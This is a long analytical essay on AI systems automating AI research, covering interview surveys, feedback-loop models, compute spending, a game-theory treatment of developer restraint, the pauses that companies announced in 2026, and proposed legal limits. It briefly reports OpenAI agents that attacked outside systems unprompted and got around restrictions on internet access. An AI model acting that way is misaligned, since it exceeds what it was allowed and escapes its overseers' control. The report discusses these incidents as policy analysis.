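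According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 people expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. In the results section, only 10 of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected AI companies to keep such models internal, while 4 expected public release and 6 gave mixed answers. The lower figure is safer to use because the paper breaks it down. On either count, more people expected internal use than public release.

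The most common reason, raised in 12 interviews, was that a company would not want to speed up its competitors. The scarcity of compute came up in ten. One former employee of a frontier company guessed that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, which would make research a better use of chips than serving customers.

However, the need for money came up in ten interviews. A startup founder said the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, which requires growing revenue. A PhD student expected companies to keep their full models to themselves and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate them, much as OpenBrain does with Agent-3-mini. This would let a company earn revenue without giving up its internal advantage.

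Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often thought it would take new breakthroughs. Company researchers have watched internal tools improve, and they regularly discuss these scenarios at work. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such companies, which also have an incentive to impress investors. Academia has the opposite bias because it rewards criticism. One PhD student said that raising such ideas there could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

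Only two of the 25 participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, and 20 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews, and compute came up as a possible limit in 11. Many participants expected AI to find it harder to come up with good research ideas than to carry them out. Two thought the hardest part would be telling good ideas from bad ones.

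The interviewers also asked about red lines, which they defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. The interviewees disagreed about them. A forecasting researcher pointed out that a more concrete threshold, such as a test score, is easier to apply but less closely tied to the danger. Others thought it would be very hard to verify that companies were complying, or worried that an early limit could block useful work and a late one could be useless.

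According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured transparency-based measures, such as mandatory reports on research automation and more visibility into internal deployment. But by the paper's count, only five people clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. These findings are compatible because someone may want both reporting and red lines. The study therefore supports reporting much more strongly than it supports using reporting in place of limits.

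The study is more useful for the reasons people gave than for its percentages, because the sample is too small and selective to show what the field as a whole believes. Of the 182 people invited, 25 took part, and ten of them came through personal contacts or referrals. The first author alone identified the themes in the interviews, and Claude sorted people's positions for the charts. The interviews also took place before the 2026 models came out.

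### If growth comes from the whole economy

Some writers at Epoch AI expect a different kind of takeoff, in which growth comes mainly from using AI across the whole economy and less from automating AI research alone. A frontier-company researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed similarly said that AI companies know far less about every other field than about AI, so they have strong incentives to sell their models to people who can use them in those fields.

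AI 2027 also includes broad automation, but mostly after the feedback loop in AI research has produced superintelligence. By the end of 2028, factories directed by Agent-5 produce a million robots a month. Someone who expects broad automation to come first would instead expect customers' spending to pay for more chips and power plants, and the extra compute to lead to better AI. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether algorithmic progress or the supply of compute can speed up more.

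How much a limit on internal use would slow progress depends on how much of the speedup comes from AI doing research. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute half of normal progress to better algorithms and half to more compute. In their version of June 2027, algorithms improve at ten times the normal pace and compute grows at its normal pace, so overall progress is 5.5 times as fast as usual. Taking AI out of research would return progress to the normal pace, a loss of over 80 per cent. If AI instead only doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, while customer demand made compute grow twice as fast, overall progress would double, and taking AI out of research would reduce it by only a quarter.

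## How do public AI products speed up AI research?

Public products earn money for chips, bring in customer data, give rivals something to copy and give other researchers better tools. Release therefore matters somewhat for takeoff, though most of these effects take a year or more to reach AI research. The main exception is that if a developer can't use its own model for research, it could use a rival's public model.

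### Money

Cunningham and colleagues add sales to their model with a new quantity, Y, which can stand for one AI company's revenue or for the output of the whole economy. Better models raise Y, which then pays for more training compute (T), experiment compute (E), research inference (K) and data (D). If ε(Y,C) is the elasticity of Y with respect to capability, and likewise for the other pairs, acceleration sustains itself when:

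loop gain + ε(Y,C) × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)] + ε(Y,C) × ε(C,A) × [ε(dA/dt,E) + ε(dA/dt,K)] / β > 1

The first term is the research loop inside the developer. The second covers sales that pay for larger training runs and more data, which improve models even if nobody finds a better algorithm. The third covers sales that pay for experiments and AI researchers, who find better algorithms. Because the terms are added together, several loops can pass the threshold together even if none would alone. If better models brought in no extra money, ε(Y,C) would be zero and only the research loop would remain.

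Cunningham and colleagues don't estimate the economic terms, but we can make a rough upper estimate from the growth rates they cite. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold, so effective compute, the product of the two, has grown about 13.5-fold. Since 13.5 to the power 0.42 is about 3, each 1 per cent rise in effective compute has accompanied a rise of about 0.42 per cent in revenue. If better models caused all of that revenue growth, the second term is 0.42 even without counting data. For the invented developer that spends 70 per cent of its research budget on compute, the third term is about 0.3.

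The total of about 0.7 is larger than the 0.2 to 0.6 estimated for the research loop. It is surely too high, because some of the growth came from new customers adopting existing models. Also, if every developer spends its extra revenue on chips at once, some of the money will just raise chip prices. But the economic loops could plausibly be about as strong as the research loop. Their slowness is a better reason than their strength to expect them to matter less in a fast takeoff.

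The loop has barely started in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. But the loop is already large inside AI companies. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*.

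Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, also shows how the company uses its compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and serving free users cost an estimated $640 million at most. At least $5.93 billion, or about two thirds, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. These figures partly fill the gap in public information about how developers divide their compute, but they don't separate research inference from training and experiments.

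Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so between mid-2024 and mid-2025 it ordered much of the compute it used in early 2026. When it placed those orders, it had never earned more than $1.16 billion in half a year, and customers' payments could not have covered them. It was relying on investors and on sales it expected to make later.

Cunningham and colleagues think this is typical, and that AI developers rely more on investors' expectations than on current revenue for funding. The latest quarterly figures fit that view well for OpenAI and less well for Anthropic. The figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), and the last row is simple arithmetic. OpenAI and Anthropic have historically counted revenue differently.

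| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | About $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | About 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss | $567 million | $10.9 billion |
| Share of operating costs that revenue covers | About 97% | About 48% |

Anthropic will need far more money to pay for the compute it has ordered. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion. That money would pay for about seven years of compute at the early 2026 rate of spending, but only about 15 months at $103 billion a year.

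Revenue also affects what investors expect. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow between the end of September and the end of November, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections. A long run of such results would make it harder to finance the next round of chips, even if customers were never going to pay for most of them directly.

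Investors may also be paying for AI that speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the company's business plan and warning that it will lose to its rivals without it. If investors believe that, limiting the internal use of AI for research could also reduce the money available for compute.

In the short run, products use chips that could otherwise go to research. Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as treating its compute as "a single, shared resource", and customers have consistently wanted more of it than the company has. Later, the money from products can benefit research substantially. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for serving, partner fees and marketing.

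### Data from customers

Customers give a model tasks that its developer would not have thought of. They also show where it fails, and by accepting or correcting its work they show what a good result looks like. Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI can't become superhuman at most things without this kind of contact with the world, even if AI research is fully automated. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming for it. Reed expects an AI that improves itself in isolation to get ever higher test scores but gain little ability outside the laboratory.

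He starts from the idea that models get good at what they practise. Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI, says an engineer spends a week building each one to fix a single failure in a frontier model. Models have improved quickly at coding because the internet is full of code. For most other jobs, it has advice and commentary but few records of anyone doing the work. A model can therefore write convincingly about strategy in the card game Dominion and still play the game badly.

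Reed argues that even if better algorithms let models learn more from each example, they won't help where there are no examples. He also doubts that developers can simulate the missing data, because an AI that doesn't yet understand a task can't tell whether its simulation is realistic. Some of the information doesn't exist in advance. For example, nobody knows exactly what customers will prefer until they choose. He therefore expects abilities outside coding to arrive through gradual use across the economy, and credits the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with a similar idea, a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

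Reed concludes that policymakers' growing attention to internal deployment may be misplaced. His argument doesn't fully support this, because AI research is one of the areas where developers least need outside data. He acknowledges that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for coding. Its researchers provide real tasks every day, notice the failures and can often measure the results. A lack of customer data might therefore slow AI's progress in law or medicine but not in AI research.

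Developers could also get practice data without selling anything. Reed suggests that Anthropic could build factories and have the workers wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks this would still tie progress to the pace of the real economy, partly because it would cost so much. But a company with $131 billion could afford to collect a lot of data this way.

The most serious objection concerns continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. If automated researchers invented a system that learned new work much faster than people do, it might need only brief contact with each industry. Reed replies that the automated researchers couldn't tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems. This seems too pessimistic because a developer already has many kinds of problems and could hold some back to test how quickly each method learns them.

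The evidence on how much data matters is mixed. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software. This suggests that test scores exaggerate ability, though maintainers would still accept the rest. He also cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge for the view that recent efficiency gains came largely from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work by Ho and others, which found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same amount of data, so a data shortage would be less likely.

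Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that better algorithms will keep raising capability at about the same rate as before, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily as compute has multiplied. But the index consists of benchmarks, so it can't test Reed's claim that benchmarks are the problem. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of what developers spend on data, and nobody seems to have measured how much customers' use improves the next model.

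Where customers already use AI heavily, their corrections could go into the next round of training, so the delay may be only a few months. In jobs where AI is still rare, developers will get this data only as businesses adopt AI, which could take years.

### Copying by rivals

Once a model is public, other developers can ask it questions and train their own models on the answers, a technique called distillation. This can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, American companies are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America.

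The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped improving their models. American developers made the same progress in four to eight months. This implies that Chinese developers would advance at a third to two thirds of the American pace as they ran out of newer models and ideas to borrow. The estimate is based on judgement rather than measurement, and it doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of borrowed algorithms.

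Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, helps followers catch up but does much less to improve the best models. The imitating model has no examples of work better than the original's. The developer with the best model has no better model to copy, so distillation can't replace the research its own models were doing. But it can give many more researchers an assistant nearly as good as the best one.

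Keeping a model private would make it much harder to distil, but rivals might still steal the algorithms or the model itself. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state.

### Other people's research

Researchers at rival companies, at universities and in open-source projects can use a released model for their own AI research. Some of their discoveries then reach the model's developer through papers, shared software and new employees. Burtsev's reproduction number measures how much further improvement each small improvement leads to. He extends it to several developers, each of whose progress depends on its own earlier improvements and on transfers from the others, including shared access to models.

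If two identical firms each have an own gain of 0.7 and a transfer of 0.4 to the other, neither could keep an improvement going alone, because each unit would lead to only 0.7 of a unit in the next cycle. Their combined value is 1.1, so together their improvements grow. In Burtsev's general version, the combined value is the spectral radius of a matrix of gains and transfers, which for two identical firms equals the own gain plus the transfer.

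If a law barred each firm from using its own model for research, but each used the other's product just as effectively, the own gain would fall to 0 and the transfer would rise from 0.4 to 1.1. This is because each firm would get from its rival the 0.7 that it used to get from its own model. The combined value would still be 1.1. The table follows a single one-unit improvement that starts at firm 1.

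| Development cycle | Own models allowed: firm 1 | Own models allowed: firm 2 | Own models barred: firm 1 | Own models barred: firm 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After one cycle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.10 |
| After two cycles | 0.65 | 0.56 | 1.21 | 0 |

The total grows by 10 per cent per cycle in both cases. Under the ban, the improvement moves back and forth between the firms. Even if both firms obey it, a ban on using their own models therefore does not slow growth unless it also covers everyone else's models.

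A rival's product may help a firm less than the firm's own model did. If it provides only a fraction q of that help, the combined value is 0.4 + 0.7q, which stays above 1 only if q is more than about 0.86. Measures like those in Claude Fable 5, which weakened the model's help with frontier development, would lower q. A firm's own model may also be better suited to its private code and tools.

Release dates also matter. If firms can use their own models as soon as they finish them but must wait six months for a rival's, relying on rivals' models turns a six-month development cycle into a twelve-month one. With a combined value of 1.1, an improvement could then grow by at most 10 per cent in a year, rather than by up to 21 per cent. The ban would slow the loop but not end it, and a developer could slow its rival further by delaying releases.

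Burtsev also compares three imaginary worlds that differ in how hard developers work on research, how quickly improvements feed back and how much developers benefit from each other's work.

| World | Research effort | Feedback delay (years) | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories with weak transfer | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem with strong transfer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
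| Global competition with uneven transfer | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The open ecosystem has the shortest final stage even though it has the least research effort, and none of its developers could sustain acceleration alone. Burtsev chose all of these values for illustration, including the strong transfer that produces the result. The example shows that a takeoff could depend more on exchange between developers than on any one company's internal loop, but nobody has measured the transfers, so it may not describe today's industry. Strong transfer could also come from published research and shared software, even if developers kept their best models private.

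Most of the near-term effect probably comes from other AI companies using these products. A university group can use the same research assistant as a frontier developer, but it usually can't afford to test the assistant's ideas on large models. If important techniques only work at large scale, free access to a top model will help such a group much less than it helps a rival AI company with its own data centres.

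### How soon could these replace internal use?

Suppose a law stops a leading developer from using its own models for AI research but doesn't restrict its products. If the law still allows rivals' models, the developer's researchers could switch to one within days. They would lose some time adapting their tools and might worry about revealing secrets to a competitor. But if the rival's model were nearly as good, they could recover most of the lost AI labour within months.

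If the law covers every model, nothing else replaces that labour as quickly. Customers' corrections could improve the next product within months, but the researchers couldn't use that product for their work. Distillation could also bring followers closer to the leader within months, but it wouldn't give the leader anything new.

Money from customers could make up for some of the loss, but only over years. New orders take 12 to 18 months to become usable compute, which allows larger training runs and more experiments but can't supply the missing AI labour. The data needed for broad ability outside AI research would also take years to collect, because it depends on how quickly businesses adopt AI. Under a law that covered all models, public products would therefore do little to replace internal research use in the first year, but they might replace a good deal of it over five years, especially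 if progress depends more on compute than on research labour.

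## Why do developers automate their own research, and can one of them hold back alone?

Developers automate their own research because a model that can do AI research may be worth more to them as a researcher than as a product. A developer that holds back alone risks falling behind, even if all of them would be better off holding back together. OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their work in 2026 without a binding agreement, so one company can hold back for weeks. Whether it can hold back for longer depends mostly on how far ahead it is and how much it can learn about its rivals.

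### Selling compute or using it for research

A developer has already paid for its chips, so the cost of using them for research inference is the sales it gives up. Suppose a block of inference compute could either earn $10 million in profit from customers or, if research agents used it, bring the next model forward by a day. Research is the better use if that model will earn over $10 million a day more profit than the current one.

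Using a block of compute for research can also bring later models forward. If two more models follow the next one, each adding $15 million a day, and all three arrive a day sooner, the block is worth $45 million. But researchers use AI for their most valuable jobs first, so each further block is worth less. A developer that wants the most profit moves compute into research until the last block is worth only as much there as it would earn from serving customers.

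A lead over rivals makes research more valuable. If a rival will have an equally good model by June, each day earlier that the developer releases its own gives it another day as the only seller. Selling the current model can shorten that lead, because rivals can distil it or use it for their own research. If a $10 million sale brings the rival's model forward by a day, and a day as the only seller is worth $10 million, the developer gains nothing from the sale. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models because OpenAI staff were using Anthropic's coding agent in the run-up to GPT-5.

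Fist and Khan of the think tank Institute for Progress write that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. If progress speeds up, the same delay will leave a larger gap between a company's internal models and those available to everyone else.

Developers are also short of researchers. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy analyst Dean Ball notes that they routinely offer the best ones tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. He considers that automating researchers' work could make efficiency gains come anywhere from 20 per cent faster to ten times faster, though he thinks tenfold is unlikely. A developer that doesn't know how large the speedup would be may still invest heavily, for fear that a rival will find out first.

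Leading developers say they aim to automate their own research. Fist and Khan cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the company aimed to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that all the leading laboratories were focused on self-improving AI.

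### A game between two developers

A simple game helps to show when holding back makes sense. Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to race, by using their newest models for AI research, or hold back, by not doing so. Each starts with a payoff of 5. A developer that races alone gains 2 from its lead, while the other loses 4, because a company that loses its customers and investors may never recover. Each developer that races also lowers both payoffs by 1, to reflect the danger that someone loses control of an AI system. The numbers are invented, and A's payoff comes first in each cell.

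| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| A races | 6, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B holds back, A gets 6 by racing and 5 by holding back. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 3 each, although each would have got 5 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off.

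Restraint fails here because each developer rates the danger of its own racing at only 1, which is less than it could gain by leading or lose by falling behind. The result changes if developers fear losing control more.

| Cost of the danger from each developer that races | A's best choice if B holds back | A's best choice if B races |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Race | Race |
| Between 2 and 4 | Hold back | Race |
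| Above 4 | Hold back | Hold back |

When the harm from the danger is between 2 and 4, A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If the harm is 3, A should hold back when it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Holding back is harder to justify with more competitors. If A has three rivals who decide independently, and A falls behind if even one of them races, A must be about 79 per cent sure that each will hold back.

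Both developers also have to share the fear. If A puts the danger at 5 and B puts it at 1, A holds back alone and B takes the lead. The payoffs count only harm to the developers themselves. Losing control of a powerful AI system would mostly harm other people, so a developer may choose to race even when society loses a great deal.

### When restraint can last

Developers make this choice again and again, so each can respond to what the other did before. Return to the first table, where the danger costs 1, and suppose that both hold back each month until one of them notices the other racing, after which both race for good. A cheater gains 1 a month until the other notices, then loses 2 a month compared with continued restraint. Restraint lasts if

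δ^k ≥ 1/3

where δ (delta) is how much a developer values each month relative to the one before, and k is the number of months before the other notices. If δ is 0.9, restraint can survive a delay of ten months. If δ is 0.7, it can survive only three.

Developers can keep a model unreleased for months, so a rival that watches only public releases might learn of cheating too late. A developer that expects takeoff to settle the race within a year will also care little about what happens afterwards, which makes δ smaller. So restraint is hardest to sustain when developers expect a fast takeoff.

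Developers know little about each other's internal use. OpenAI says it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The AI Futures Project suggests that risk assessments trusted by every company could help by putting the companies in something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where they could reduce the risks they take step by step. It warns that this arrangement would be fragile, because a single company could break it and restart the race.

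Competition law complicates agreements between developers to hold back. According to Lawfare, a company that pauses on its own raises little antitrust concern, because the main American provision on collusion applies to agreements between companies. The legal risk grows as companies commit to pausing together. A developer therefore faces the least legal risk when it holds back alone, but that is also when holding back hurts it most, because it has no assurance that its rivals will do the same.

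A developer that accepts the disadvantages of holding back alone may still not slow takeoff much. If the leader stops while a runner-up two months behind keeps racing, the frontier is delayed by about two months. The delay would be longer if the runner-up had been relying on the leader's models or ideas.

### What the companies have said

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. That fits a game in which falling behind is the worst outcome, since a company with a large lead can be more cautious without falling behind.

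Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies asked for the means to pace automated AI development. Then, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems without being asked to. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it making models safer.

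Amodei proposed three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as an employee, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to coordinate worldwide. The first is the only step Anthropic committed to taking alone, and it makes the company's behaviour more visible without requiring it to slow down. It is probably the easiest place to start and could make later restraint more credible, but the evaluators can reassure OpenAI only if they can report what they see.

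The other companies' leaders replied within days. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects most of the replies, and ETV Bharat reported Mark Zuckerberg's in September.

- Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators too. A day later he said companies need not wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law to begin.
- Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right".
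- Hassabis called the direction correct and pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body.
- Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He cited Meta's decision to delay one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan. Altman made a specific promise to admit evaluators, but Musk committed to nothing.

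Critics questioned Amodei's motives. The investor David Sacks said that the easiest way for a company not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. One company's restraint does not bind its rivals, but Sacks has a point about companies that describe the danger as extreme. In the game above, a developer that fears the danger from its own racing enough would stop even if its rival did not, so one that keeps going must think falling behind would be worse.

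Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race when it called for it to slow down, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, likened the leading companies' request for looser competition rules to a cartel. A common limit could preserve the leaders' advantage, even if their concern is sincere. This risk is a reason for governments to set and enforce the limit, but it doesn't show that pacing is unnecessary.

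Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers a more optimistic account of acting alone. He says that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". He writes that it works best for the leading company, but being ahead also accelerates the field.

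OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators gives this account some support. But a developer loses much less by admitting evaluators than by giving up its best research assistant, so the same pressure may not be enough to get other developers to show real restraint.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic did more than make statements. The table lists the main pauses that they announced.

| When | What the developer paused | Reason it gave | How the pause ended |
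|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, for two weeks | Agents had attacked outside systems, and Astra might have critical cyber capabilities | Training resumed |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models, and inference in which they used tools | Agents had got around restrictions on internet access | No clear end by 1 December |
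| November 2026 | Anthropic: the first stage of training its next flagship model | Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards and better alignment | Anthropic planned to start in January |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both reasons for the August pause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety during the pause. Anthropic said in late August that it, too, had stopped some work that summer, halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

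The September pause is the most relevant to internal research use. According to OpenAI's report, quoted by the Press Trust of India, it covered "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)". Research agents use tools constantly, so the rule should have kept OpenAI's staff from using its most capable models as agents, though they could presumably still use older ones. OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a real disadvantage to competitors but gave no figure. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, it was unclear at the start of December whether the pause had ended.

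Unlike OpenAI's delay, Anthropic's was not forced by a safety incident. The company postponed the training run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued, which Amodei expected to make up for part of the lost time. AI agents could keep looking for better algorithms during the delay, so it limited training more than it limited the research loop.

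On 30 November Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said the wait could grow over time, and he proposed 60 to 90 days for a law that would cover everyone. Anthropic's own wait is thus about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to follow it too. This difference is what one would expect from a company that wants to slow down but is afraid of falling behind.

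OpenAI published its own essay on limits within hours. It proposed that companies show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. It favoured setting the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Webtekno notes that the essay offers no way to enforce the limits. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because the company measured them on its own private code. Rivals therefore can't yet learn much from perplexity about whether OpenAI is holding back.

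### The race between countries

Even if American developers coordinated with each other, they might still worry about China. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. If that's right, American developers have some room to slow down. With a six-month lead, they could slow to half speed without losing any of it, and at quarter speed the lead would last two years. This is somewhat optimistic, since China could still copy whatever the slower American developers produced.

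The AI Futures Project gives several reasons for the United States to slow down even without an international agreement. China might choose to do the same, and the experience would help if the two countries later agreed on limits. If China got close, American companies could speed up again. The project also thinks American companies are so vulnerable to theft that, if they race, China might soon steal the most advanced systems they build. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters most. But slowing down alone would gain only about a year, whereas an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

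Amodei says that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to pace development while keeping advanced chips from China and making American models harder to copy. Anthropic has argued that if China took the lead, authoritarian governments would shape the rules for AI and the best models would enable large-scale automated repression.

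In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also doubts that a slightly better model would bring military dominance, since factories, energy, engineers and alliances matter too. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he questions the assumption that the United States would still control it.

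These questions matter for limits on using AI for AI research. A lead of a few months may be worth little if ordinary industrial strength still decides the outcome. If takeoff is fast, the lead could be worth a great deal, but the danger of losing control is also greatest.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed Amodei's September essay. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The two governments did agree that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. That could help each learn about the other's accidents, but not about how much the other uses AI for research.

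### Giving rivals the internal model

Another proposal, "internal model transparency", would reduce the reward for racing. A developer that uses a model internally would also have to offer it to researchers at competing developers. Unlike Howard's suggestion, this would let the leader's own staff keep using the model.

Suppose developer A has the best coding model and developer B has the best scientific data. Today A can use its coding model to build a science model that beats B's. Under the rule, B could use the same coding model along with its better data, so A would have less reason to invest in AI that is good at AI research. Each developer might prefer to let another pay to build such a model and then use it.

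In the game above, the rule would shrink both the gain from racing alone and the loss from falling behind. If both fell to 0.5 while the loss from the danger stayed at 1, holding back would be better whatever the rival did. The rule would also make it harder for one company to get far better AI than anyone else. Extending access to independent testers could reveal dangers the model's developer had missed.

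The practical problems are considerable:

- A regulator would have to decide which companies get access, and a small group could become a protected club.
- A developer could offer rivals a weakened version of the model or charge a price that nobody would pay.
- Checking what a company uses internally would require more technical expertise than the American government has now.
- Rivals might distil the model, or avoid it for fear of revealing their research plans to its owner.
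- Chinese developers could go on automating their research without sharing anything, unless China joined the arrangement.

Under the rule, developers would also still have a strong commercial reason to build better coding models, because customers pay for them. In the short run, the rule would probably speed up AI progress by helping weaker developers catch up. In Burtsev's model of two identical firms, each with an own gain of 0.7, raising the transfer between them from 0.4 to 0.6 would raise their combined reproduction number from 1.1 to 1.3. Having more developers near the frontier would also make it harder to agree on a slowdown later.

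## What limits on using AI to improve AI have been proposed?

The proposed limits range from an international ban on frontier AI research to rules that only require developers to understand and report what their models do. Few restrict internal research use without also restricting training runs or commercial products. The closest is the AI Futures Project's suggestion that only models at least about nine months old be used to help with AI research. Existing law mostly requires plans and reports from developers.

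### Stopping the research itself

MIRI's draft international agreement is the strictest proposal. It would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and check what their owners do with them. It would also outlaw research that brings artificial superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, whether people or models do that research. Companies could presumably keep selling existing models. MIRI thinks the agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it today, but accepts that they lack the political will and that better AI methods could weaken the limits.

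In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. The proposed treaty prohibits the rapid acceleration that automated AI research could cause, but lets AI keep improving at roughly its historical pace. It also requires companies to publish all their AI research, which makes cheating easier to spot and discourages companies from paying for discoveries that their competitors would get for free.

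Plan A's treaty would restrict dangerous new training but still let companies run and sell models, as Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. The limits tighten twice in the scenario. For about six months in 2029, the two countries ban all AI research that needs a lot of compute. According to *AI 2040 transparency plan*, inspectors could enforce such a ban by checking declared chips and visiting data centres, without seeing anyone's algorithms. Around 2035 there is a near-total pause in the growth of AI's cognitive abilities, according to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*.

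A long slowdown would leave both countries with many chips not being used for AI research. If the treaty then collapsed, those chips could drive a very fast takeoff. Plan A therefore includes a mechanism called "mutually assured compute destruction".

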